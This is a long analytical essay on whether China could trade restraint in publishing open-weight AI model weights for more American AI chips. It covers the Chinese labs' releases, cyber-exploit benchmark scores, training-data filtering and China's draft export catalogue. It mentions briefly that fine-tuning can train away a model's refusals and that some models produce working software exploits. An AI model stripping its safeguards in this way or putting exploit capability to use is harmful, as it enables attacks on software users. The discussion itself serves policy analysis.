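# Could China trade restraint on open-weight AI models for American compute?

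## What are open-weight models, and what would be exchanged?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Chinese companies now publish the strongest open-weight models. The United States has restricted the sale of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. In principle, China could agree to hold back the weights of some models, and in return the United States could let China have more compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Neither government has publicly proposed such an exchange.

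### Weights, downloads and APIs

A language model is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values. Before training, those values are random, and so is the output. During training, the developer's software runs the function over enormous amounts of text, compares each prediction of the next word with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the values slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Later rounds do something similar with exercises that software can score, such as programming tasks. The final values are called the weights. They are stored in a set of files, and anyone with a copy of those files has the model.

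The files are large. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the download page for the biggest open-weight model so far, lists 2.8 trillion parameters (in practice, another word for weights). At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, and holding them in memory would take about twenty of Nvidia's H200 chips. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) puts the cost of hardware for running the most capable models at full capacity in the millions of dollars. Other models need less. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives a minimum of 217 gigabytes for the model of that name from the Beijing company Z.ai, which is still far beyond an ordinary laptop. Anyone can download these models, but the big ones can mostly be run only by people who have a data centre or the money to rent part of one.

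The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model as a service. Their software sends requests through an API, an online interface, to the provider's servers, which run the model and return the answer. The provider usually charges by the token, a word or piece of a word. Alibaba's newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, according to Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. A developer can also sell access to a model whose weights are free to download. DeepSeek does this with V4.1-Flash, charging off-peak prices of 15 cents per million fresh input tokens and 60 cents per million output tokens, according to Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*.

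For the bargain, the important difference between API access and open weights is who controls the model. An API provider can read requests, refuse some of them, ban a customer or switch the model off. DeepSeek (2026) announced in September that it was phasing out its older V4-Pro and would redirect every request for it to V4.1-Flash, but people who had already downloaded V4-Pro's weights could go on running them. They could also fine-tune the weights, which means continuing the training on data of their own choosing, to produce a derivative model. One benign example is Singapore's Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, which adapts Alibaba's Qwen to the languages of Southeast Asia. Fine-tuning can also train a model to stop refusing to help with an attack.

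Developers can copy some of a closed model's abilities without access to its weights. In a process called distillation, they train another model on the closed model's outputs, which they can get with an API account. The copy is usually imperfect, but it can gain much of the original's skill. A promise to keep weights private would therefore slow the spread of a model's abilities but not stop it.

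### Open weights and open source

Chinese companies and officials generally call their models "open source". People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) concedes that in AI the term mostly means open weights. In ordinary software, open source means the author publishes the human-readable code under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. The nearest equivalent for an AI model would include its training code and training data, or at least enough information about the data for a specialist to assemble a similar dataset.

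Few releases go that far. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, it also published a technical report and parts of its infrastructure, including code for spreading the model across many chips, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). The materials listed there do not include training data, so an outsider can run and alter K3 but could not rebuild it from scratch.

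Licences vary too. DeepSeek releases its latest weights under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, including commercial use. Moonshot wrote its own licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai also wrote its own for its large GLM-5.3, but released the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT licence. These differences matter to companies but very little to someone who wants to use a model for a cyberattack. An agreement aimed at misuse would therefore have to govern the publication of weights, whatever the licence.

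### Who publishes what

Four Chinese developers account for most of the attention. Their newest models, as of early December 2026, differ in how open they are:

| Developer | Newest model | Status of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash, updated 17 October | Published |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 23 October | Published in early November |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max, 16 November | Closed |
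| Z.ai (also called Zhipu) | GLM-5.4, 23 November | Not published at launch; release planned |

DeepSeek's entry is the smallest model in a new family, and a larger V4.1-Pro is on the way. Moonshot sold K3.1 Pro through its apps and API for about twelve days before releasing the weights on Hugging Face, the American site where most developers post their models. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) dates the release to 5 November. Z.ai is moving more slowly with GLM-5.4, which it opened first to subscribers of its coding service. Yicai's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026) reports that the general API will follow a safety assessment. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, quotes the company's plan to release the weights "responsibly after completing necessary safety hardening", but the plan gives no date.

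Alibaba has gone furthest towards closing its models. In July its Qwen team said it would soon publish the weights of Qwen3.8, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). By November the company was launching a flagship of the same size and keeping it closed. It still gives away smaller models. TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen to open-source Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, previewing Qwen4 architecture* (2026) covered one such release in August.

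Besides these four, the delivery company Meituan has built LongCat-2.0, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and MiniMax was planning a model with 2.7 trillion, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*. Baidu has moved in the opposite direction from Alibaba, long keeping its models closed and then beginning to publish the weights of some flagships, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025). A Chinese promise would have to cover all of these companies, whose business models differ.

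American and European companies also publish weights. Many Chinese labs started by building on Meta's open-weight Llama models, according to Stanford HAI. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, with 117 billion parameters, in August 2025, and Google has a family of small open models called Gemma. The French company Mistral published Mistral Large 3 in December 2025. It is the largest of the three, with 675 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Webster's August 2026 claim that American AI companies keep even their trailing models closed is a little too strong, given gpt-oss and Gemma, but it does describe the GPT and Claude models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell.

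### Restraint that developers already practise

Release restraint here means any promise to withhold certain weights, delay their publication, alter them before publication, or publish them only after testing. Chinese developers have already tried several versions of this without a treaty.

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks, until 28 August, because the model had turned out better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. According to figures that Cornelißen takes from Z.ai's own documentation, the model scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, up from 24.4 for the previous version.

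Moonshot instead removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the company's results on an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% of the tasks. A version of K3.1 Pro trained with that material included solved 90.5%, and the released version solved 81%, so removing the material reduced the gain over K3 by about a sixth. If those numbers are typical, filtering the training data is a weak form of restraint, and a government worried about hacking would want developers to withhold the weights.

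### Why chips are worth bargaining over

AI companies need advanced chips both to train models and to run them for users. Training a large model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and a company with fewer or slower chips must train a smaller model, wait longer or find a more efficient method. Every answer to a user also takes chip time. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that in July 2026 Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. The same chips often have to do both jobs, so serving more customers can delay or weaken a company's next model.

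The best chips for this work come from American designers, above all Nvidia, and companies need a US government licence to sell the advanced ones to China. Enforcement has caused tension, and in July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. A compute concession would be any American step that gives China more compute. Washington could license better chips or more of them, or it could allow remote access, in which Chinese firms rent chips in data centres outside China.

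The two halves of the trade are linked. A company that lacks the compute to serve all its users can publish its model's weights and let others run the model on their own machines. Webster lists the chip shortage among the reasons open release suits Chinese start-ups, and more compute would weaken that reason.

### An example of the exchange

Suppose the two governments signed the following agreement, with numbers invented for illustration. China would bar its companies from publishing a model's weights for two years after its launch if the model solves more than 85% of the tasks in an agreed test of exploiting software flaws. In return, the United States would license the sale to China of 500,000 chips a year, of a better type than it otherwise allows. Chinese companies could still build models above the 85% threshold, use them and sell access through an API, much as Alibaba does with Qwen4-Max.

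The 85% line is a capability threshold, a measured level of ability above which a rule applies. Which models could be released depends heavily on where the negotiators set it. Moonshot's in-house scores illustrate this, although a real agreement would need a test that both sides trusted. At 85%, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 81%, could be released, but DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7%, would have had to wait until September 2028. At 50%, both models would have had to wait, and only the older K3 would have passed. Moonshot's released models went from 33% to 81% in about three months, so most Chinese flagship models of 2027 would probably exceed either threshold.

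Two years is also a long time in this field. DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous, on 20 January 2025 (DeepSeek, 2026). If every model were delayed by two years, the public still would not have R1.

Nobody can recall published weights, a point Constantin makes about open models in general. A developer who regrets a release can take down the download page, but every existing copy remains intact. Any deal could therefore cover only future models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3 are already out and would remain available.

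The United States also cannot take back a delivered chip. It can refuse further shipments, but the chips already in Chinese data centres will keep working until they fail or become too slow to be worth the electricity. If the deal broke down, China would keep every chip it had received and could publish all the withheld weights in an afternoon, although a model published a year late attracts fewer users than it would have at launch. The United States therefore risks more by delivering first, which is why the chips in the example arrive in yearly batches.

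## What could China promise, and can Beijing make its companies comply?

China could promise a two-year delay for models above a hacking threshold, as in the example above. It could instead ban their release outright, which would be a much bigger concession, or merely agree to warn Washington before each release. Any promise would depend on the Chinese government's considerable power over about ten companies. Since October 2026, developers have had to register certain AI technologies with the Commerce Ministry before exporting them, and the ministry treats publishing weights as a kind of export. So far, though, the ministry has been letting releases through.

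### From a full ban to advance notice

The strongest promise China could make would be a permanent ban on publishing the weights of any model above a capability threshold. Chinese developers could then only sell access to their best models, and would give up the downloads and derivative models that come with open release. Some of the models' capabilities would still spread through API access and distillation. The ban also would not bind developers in other countries, such as Mistral or OpenAI, which would eventually reach the same level. Even a full ban would therefore only delay the open release of models this capable, and the length of the delay would depend on how far behind the next open developer is.

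One alternative to a test-score threshold is a negative list of models that developers may not open, which the Chinese scholar Huang Li has proposed. According to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), the list would cover any model whose weights could help someone synthesise the components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Read literally, the vulnerability criterion would cover nearly every current flagship, since any good coding model can find some vulnerabilities. A usable version would need to specify a measured level of ability, so negotiators would still have to choose a test.

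China could instead let companies distribute weights to domestic users but not to foreigners. Legal experts at a Chinese court roundtable in May suggested this for the most sensitive models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Developers would lose their foreign users, but the Chinese state would keep a benefit it values. Cheung and Wang point out that government, financial and military users with their own copy of a model can run it offline on classified data, and no supplier can cut them off.

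A domestic-only release could leak. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive, and one disgruntled employee at a customer could post them online. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and somebody put them on the public internet about a week later. Limiting distribution to twenty vetted organisations might prevent a leak for a while, but a download page that checks for a Chinese phone number probably would not.

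Under a delay, all the weights still become public eventually. Developers lose some of the attention that comes with a launch, and the people who maintain vulnerable software gain time to fix it. Chinese companies already accept short delays, such as Z.ai's with GLM-5.3 and the 11 days Moonshot took to publish Kimi K3's weights. A longer delay would add to Chinese models' existing lag. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the American frontier in cyber capability, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). If that lag stayed the same, a one-year delay would leave the best downloadable Chinese model about sixteen months behind the best American ones, and defenders with access to the American models could spend those months looking for flaws.

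A promise to release models only after testing could delay a release by a few days or block it entirely, depending on the pass mark and who sets it. Models that pass would still spread, including any that the testers passed by mistake. The testers would have to fine-tune each model before testing it, since anyone who downloads the weights can train away its refusals.

Testing restrains a company only if some result would stop it from releasing the model. EconoTimes reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced complete working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos is a model for cybersecurity professionals, and in July only some "trusted" American organisations could use it. Z.ai knew GLM-5.3 had this ability and published its weights anyway.

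### Removing dangerous training data

Developers can also publish a model but leave dangerous material out of its training. They give up very little this way, and nearly the whole model still spreads, but the dangerous part may not stay out.

The best evidence that it can comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on filtered text. To filter it, they flagged documents containing suspicious terms, then used a small classifier model to remove the flagged ones with knowledge that might help someone make a biological weapon. The filtered models did badly on questions about such knowledge and showed no loss in unrelated abilities.

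The researchers then fine-tuned their own models for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, to see how quickly the missing knowledge would return. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models whose safeguards came only after the main training. This is important for open-weight models because anyone can fine-tune them.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them, for instance through a search tool, so filtering protects less in a model that can browse the web. They were also much smaller than current models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about 400 times as large. A model of that size might work out some of the missing facts from what the filter leaves in.

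Filtering has done less against hacking, as Moonshot's modest results with Kimi K3.1 Pro showed. This is probably because weapons biology depends on particular facts, which a filter can delete, while hacking depends mostly on general programming skill, which developers want to keep. Consistent with this, Z.ai said that GLM-5.3's unexpected gain in cyber skill came during post-training, the later rounds of practice on scored tasks. A promise to filter training data could therefore be useful against biological weapons but would probably do little against cyberattacks.

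The weakest promise on the list is advance notice. A Chinese developer might notify the US government thirty days before publishing a strong model and give US testers early access. The developer would give up some secrecy about its launch dates, but the model would still spread on schedule. Thirty days is enough to fix some of the software flaws the model can find, though many organisations take much longer to install a fix.

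China could combine several of these promises by filtering and testing every flagship model, giving notice of each release and holding back only the models above a threshold. This would burden its developers less than a general ban and still cover the models that worry Washington most.

### Beijing's hold on its companies

Chinese officials have already discussed restraint with the companies that would have to practise it. The Commerce Ministry led a series of meetings in June and early July 2026 with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Three people familiar with the talks told Reuters that participants discussed possible limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Two of them said the limits might cover both closed and more open models. One said officials also discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence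 under the national security law, and restricting who may fund AI start-ups.

These accounts come from anonymous sources, the talks had not reached a decision, and the ministry did not respond to Reuters. Two of the sources said that the scope was still open and that any limits might apply only to future models. Two also said that Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against China, a motive that has little to do with stopping criminals or terrorists. That worry would give Beijing a reason to keep its best models at home, whatever the United States offers.

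Beijing's handling of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, is the best evidence of how far it will go to control AI companies. Rong (荣, 2026) describes the case in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*. Manus became famous in the spring of 2025 and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer. In December Meta announced that it would buy the company for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese agencies opened an investigation within two weeks, and in April 2026 the state planning agency prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. In August Manus announced that the deal was over and that it was independent again.

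Beijing thus stopped a large American company from keeping a company that had already left China. A developer whose staff and offices are still in Beijing or Hangzhou would be easier to pressure. Companies also need the government's goodwill. Moonshot, for example, plans to list its shares in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027, according to Rong, and would have a lot to lose from a dispute with a ministry.

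But undoing the Manus deal took about eight months, and nobody can take back published weights. To enforce limits on releases, officials would have to step in before the upload. They would have to worry about individual employees as well as companies, which may be why making leaks a national security offence came up at the meetings.

### Which releases would Beijing stop?

Chinese legal scholars have been working on that question for some time. In May 2026 the Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, held a roundtable on open-source AI. Cheung and Wang describe a three-tier scheme that Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed there. Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would simply file with a regulator. Strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and face real export controls. Core technology that affects national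 security would in principle stay closed, or its developers could open it only within a strictly controlled scope.

Another participant, Gu Lingyun, called open weights digital infrastructure with implications for sovereignty, but worried that nobody can recall them or see where they go once they are released. Both points are reasonable, and a tiered system is an attempt to act on them.

Chen's scheme is a proposal made at a court event and has no legal force, but it has been gaining ground. By late July a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining the logic of tiers to ordinary viewers. The scheme also overlaps heavily with what the United States might ask for, since its top tier amounts to a ban above a threshold and its middle tier to release after testing. If Beijing would adopt the scheme without a deal, the United States might give up compute in exchange for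 restraint it would have got anyway.

### The draft export catalogue

The closest thing to a legal basis for restraining releases is China's export catalogue, an official list of technologies that dates from 2001. The Commerce Ministry (商务部, 2025) explained at the previous revision that nobody may export technologies the catalogue prohibits, and that companies need a licence to export those it restricts. Technology outside the catalogue can be exported freely, though the exporter must register the contract. The catalogue doesn't say how officials decide on a licence. Other laws and regulations govern that review, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the 2025 version.

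On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed 40 additions. The announcement by the Commerce Ministry (商务部, 2026) puts 23 of them in AI, five in biomedicine and 12 in solar power. Across the three fields, 14 would go on the prohibited list and 26 on the restricted list. The main AI entries, as Rong and the ministry's spokesperson describe them, are these:

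| Subject | Export prohibited | Export restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on China's "core data" | Models trained on "important data"; core technology of models above set levels of compute, size or ability |
| Agents | High-performance agents made mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Agent technology above set performance levels |
| Hacking | AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities |
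| Chips and data centres | No entries | Design of advanced AI chips; technology for clusters of 10,000 or more accelerators |

"Core data" and "important data" are the two most sensitive grades of data in Chinese law. The grades apply to a model's training data, although a researcher quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes the distinction as one between "core" and "important" models. Even a small, weak model would be on the prohibited list if its developer had trained it on core data.

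The restricted list covers any model that took at least 10^26 calculations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the top ten in the world for its abilities. According to Rong, Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's Ernie 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion, but it had a top-ten ranking. Most Chinese flagship models would therefore count as restricted technology.

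Those thresholds would fit badly into a deal about misuse, because training compute and size are rough signs of general ability and don't measure skill at hacking or biology. The hacking entries are closer to Washington's concerns, but they describe specialised techniques, and it is unclear whether they would cover a general model that happens to be good at exploiting flaws. GLM-5.3 is an obvious test case, but the proposal does not name it.

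### What counts as an export

Both lists restrict only exports, and the ministry's definition of export excludes most of the companies' foreign business. In answers to reporters, which CCTV News (央视新闻) published as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson based the definition on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Selling access through an API, an app or a website is not an export, since the weights stay on the provider's servers. Installing a restricted model on a customer's machines abroad is an export, but a Chinese company that installs it in its own cloud abroad can get an automatic licence.

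The draft is milder than what Reuters reported in July, when officials were also considering limits on foreign access to closed models. The companies may have helped soften it. *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), quotes two lawyers who took part in the consultations and say the draft took up many of the companies' concerns. As a CCTV commentary account, Yuyuan Tantian had reason to present the process as friendly, but the draft's treatment of APIs supports the lawyers' account.

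Press reports have differed over open-source releases. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) mentions an exemption for technology that is already public. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* mentions that exemption and also automatic licences for open-source exports. The ministry's own texts contain both rules, and they apply to different things:

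- The controls do not cover technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are therefore outside them.
- A new open-source release of restricted AI technology is an export. It qualifies for "automatic licensing and other facilitation measures", which the spokesperson says will mostly allow export as soon as the company has filed.

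The draft does not exempt future open-weight models. A company would need a licence to publish a restricted model, and the ministry intends to grant it more or less automatically. Licences exist only for restricted technology, so a company presumably could not publish a model on the prohibited list at all.

This detail matters more to the bargain than anything else in the draft, because it means Beijing would not need a new system of control. If it agreed to hold back models above some threshold, it could keep the licence requirement and stop making the licence automatic for those models. The United States has had nothing comparable. Cheung and Wang note that even the American rule of January 2025 on exporting model weights, which Washington withdrew before it took effect, did not cover published weights.

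### The registration rule

The draft catalogue was open for public comment until 15 November, and no final version appears to have come out by early December. A separate registration rule took effect on the day of the announcement and will last until the revised catalogue replaces it.

Under this rule, a company must register on a ministry website before it exports any of the 40 technologies. The Commerce Ministry lists three kinds of transaction: transferring ownership abroad, licensing Chinese technology for use abroad, and passing control of the technology's owner to a foreign party. The ministry can add others by notice. The rule also covers exports begun but not finished by 16 October. Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is one of the 40.

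The registration form mainly covers the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price. These items suit a factory licence better than a free download, which has no particular recipient or price. The ministry does not list test results or safety measures among them.

Registration has been quick so far. By 22 October, six days after the rule began, DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered and gone ahead with open-source release and licensing abroad, according to Yuyuan Tantian. Two weeks later Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, well over the 2-trillion-parameter threshold. The rule gives the ministry a record of what companies plan to send abroad. So far it works much like the advance notice described above, except that the notice goes to Beijing.

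### Routine security rules, or a lever?

The ministry says the revision is routine and does not target any country, and it has a fair case. Officials had already revised the catalogue in 2008, 2020, 2023 and 2025, other large economies control technology exports too, and biomedicine and solar power have nothing to do with open-weight models. Most of the AI entries make sense as an effort to keep know-how in China. They would make it hard to repeat what Manus did, or to sell a chip design to a foreign partner. Beijing is also unlikely to end open releases soon, since the spokesperson promised extra help with technology exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China launched in July with 29 founding members, many of them developing countries.

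Other commentators see leverage for Beijing. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke treats the proposal as a signal that Beijing could shut off the flow of models, though it is not doing so now. Rong writes that an export control list gives China bargaining chips and a bottom line in international negotiations on AI governance. Even Yuyuan Tantian, which insists that the door remains open, looks forward to "targeted interception" of technology transfers that endanger national security.

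Both readings can be true. A licence requirement that exists for ordinary security reasons can still be useful in a negotiation, even if officials did not plan it that way. The rules could serve as a lever because the ministry could tighten them quickly, model by model if it wanted. The draft contains no evidence that Beijing designed them to win chips from the United States.

It is harder to say whether Beijing would use this power. The most authoritative statement is President Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, which people have quoted selectively. Xi called on countries to "encourage open source and openness", and many took this as a decision in favour of open weights. Webster points out that the call came under the first of four views on international AI development, and that the second was about awareness of risk and ensuring "security and controllability".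 Xi also ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. The phrase about open source dates from a 2017 government AI plan, before large language models existed.

Webster concludes that the Chinese government can certainly stop companies from releasing weights, by legal or other means, but has not decided how to balance openness against control. Officials evidently did not consider the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, since they allowed them. The October draft, which came two months after Webster's article, mostly supports his conclusion, because officials have now created a way to stop releases but still allow them.

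Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would be enough to make them close it. Identity checks and surveillance cover the Chinese internet, and the strongest models need very expensive hardware. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger. A senior engineer at Z.ai played down that danger to Cheung and Wang in July, arguing that few people have the compute to threaten China with a downloaded model, and that the one country that does, the United States, already has stronger models. That argument has been weaker since August, when GLM-5.3 came out with attack skills close to those of Mythos Preview, because a criminal group can rent the hardware to run it. If such a group used a Chinese model to shut down a Chinese hospital system or power grid, Beijing would probably end automatic licences for the most capable models without waiting for an American offer.

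## What do open releases earn for China and its developers?

Beijing can now require a licence before a company publishes a strong model. Whether it would refuse one for the sake of a deal depends on how much open releases are worth to China and its developers. The releases have won Chinese developers a huge number of users, although most downloads are of small models that an agreement on dangerous capabilities would not cover. They have been less successful at producing income, and Alibaba, whose models are the most downloaded, has kept its newest flagship closed. The Chinese state also benefits, including diplomatically, and its benefits are the hardest to measure.

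### Downloads and derivative models

Most adoption figures come from Hugging Face, which counts downloads of each model's files. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 language models there from November 2023, using the site's monthly data and later their own daily counts. Chinese models overtook American ones in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million of the Chinese total.

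The lead has grown since. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) puts Qwen's Hugging Face downloads for 2026, as of August, at about 2.05 billion, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. Alibaba also advertises more than 3 billion downloads. CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, describes that figure as the cumulative total across all platforms, while Rai's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026) gives it as the number for the past six months. The cumulative reading fits better, because Yicai Global's *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says* put the total at just over one billion in March.

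Developers also build on these models. By August they had posted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face, more than the derivatives of Google's and Meta's models combined. According to Cheung and Wang, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had counted over 100,000 in March. Lambert and Brand found that 70% of new derivatives posted in February 2026 had a Chinese base model, up from 10% in November 2023.

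Downloads are a poor measure of use, though. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so a company's automated tests can fetch the same small model thousands of times without anyone using it for real work. A bank that downloads a model once and runs it for 50,000 employees adds only one to the count. Both errors make small models look more important than large ones. About three-quarters of the downloads in Lambert and Brand's data were for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. In May 2026 a single Qwen model with 2 billion parameters had 207 million downloads. Eight of the ten most downloaded models above 250 billion parameters were Chinese, and those eight had 95 million downloads combined.

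Estimates of the Chinese share of downloads also vary by source. Stanford HAI found that Chinese developers had 17.1% of all Hugging Face downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than the Americans' 15.8%. The following March, Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share for the past year at 41%. Some of the difference is growth, and some probably comes from different ways of assigning models to countries.

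The most useful fact for the bargain is that small models dominate downloads. A rule against publishing flagships would not affect nearly all of those downloads, since a 2-billion-parameter model is a thousandth of the size that China's draft export catalogue would restrict. Companies could even keep a flagship closed and distil it into small open models. DeepSeek distilled R1 into models with as few as 1.5 billion parameters.

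### Who runs the models

Data from OpenRouter gives a closer measure of real use. OpenRouter is an American service that lets customers send requests to any of hundreds of models through one API. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by staff of OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens, without access to the text itself. Chinese open-weight models rose from about 1% of weekly tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, and averaged 13% over the year.

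In 2026 Chinese models came to handle most of the traffic on OpenRouter. A commentary in Fortune (2026) put their share above 60% in August, and at 58% among American companies in mid-July. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that total traffic reached 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, about 29 times the volume a year earlier. Six Chinese models handled 111 trillion of those tokens.

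These figures cover only OpenRouter's traffic, so they leave out developers' own APIs, the big cloud platforms, consumer apps such as ChatGPT, and models that companies run on their own machines. OpenRouter's customers are probably also quicker than most to switch models to save money. The figures measure demand for Chinese models, which differs somewhat from demand for open weights because customers can also use closed Chinese models through an API. Openness matters to American companies because an American host can run the published weights, so no data has to go to China.

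Scientific papers are a useful check on both sets of numbers. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million full-text articles for the names of language models and trained classifiers to separate the models researchers had used from those they only mentioned. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that relied on one family of models, 22% used Qwen and 3% used DeepSeek. Much of this use was in China. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimated that 37.1% of papers from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model, against 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. Open-weight models from other countries were twice as popular as Chinese ones in this second group. The 9.2% share is respectable, but far lower than the download counts would suggest.

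### From free weights to income

American developers do much better on OpenRouter when measured by spending than by traffic. Customers spend the most on implementing software, at 16.2% of the total, according to 陈 (2026), in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gets 22% of that spending, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is second with 10.1%.

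By a rough calculation, the traffic may be worth little. DeepSeek's two versions of V4.1-Flash handled about 80 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November. Those tokens would bring in $12 million if all of them were fresh input at the company's off-peak price of 15 cents per million. Output costs four times as much, but the real total is probably lower because software agents send the same text repeatedly, and DeepSeek charges a fiftieth of the price for repeated input. Other companies can also host the same weights and keep the fees.

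The start-ups argue that they become famous by giving models away. Z.ai's flagship model was closed in 2024. Cheung and Wang quote Li Zixuan, a product director at the company, as saying that after DeepSeek published R1, Z.ai's leaders realised a company could win a worldwide reputation with an open model and still earn something from its API. Li added that a Chinese company has to release open models to get into the American market at all, since "people just don't accept your API".

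But an American company that distrusts a Chinese API will run the weights on its own machines or on an American host's, and Z.ai earns nothing from either. Moonshot has tried to charge hosts through Kimi K3's licence, which requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with the company (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). Moonshot's API revenue has reportedly tripled since it released K3. Nobody can say how much of that increase came from the open weights, because K3 was also a much better model than its predecessor and would have attracted customers anyway.

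Developers can also earn money by installing their models for customers. DeepSeek has reportedly set up its models on the premises of Chinese public bodies that want to keep their data in-house. At least 72 local government agencies had integrated DeepSeek models by March 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Installation requires developers to give the weights to the customer, but not to release them publicly.

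The fame that open releases bring may help Chinese developers raise money more than it helps them win customers. Stanford HAI put Moonshot's value at about $4 billion and Z.ai's at $5.6 billion in December 2025, when both businesses were still small by American standards. Z.ai has since raised several billion dollars in a share sale, according to Sharma. A ban on open flagship models just before Moonshot's planned listing would be badly timed, because the company's reputation abroad rests on them.

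Alibaba can also profit through its cloud business, the largest in China. People who choose a free Qwen model often need to rent chips to run it, and Alibaba would like them to rent its own. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, gave this explanation in a talk that Alibaba Cloud reported. The company's cloud revenue grew by 34% in the quarter to September 2025, though some of that growth would have come without any open models. Sharma calls Qwen a funnel into the cloud business, whose AI revenue helps justify about $17 billion a year of new infrastructure. But customers can just as easily run Qwen on Amazon's servers.

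### Alibaba's dispute over Qwen

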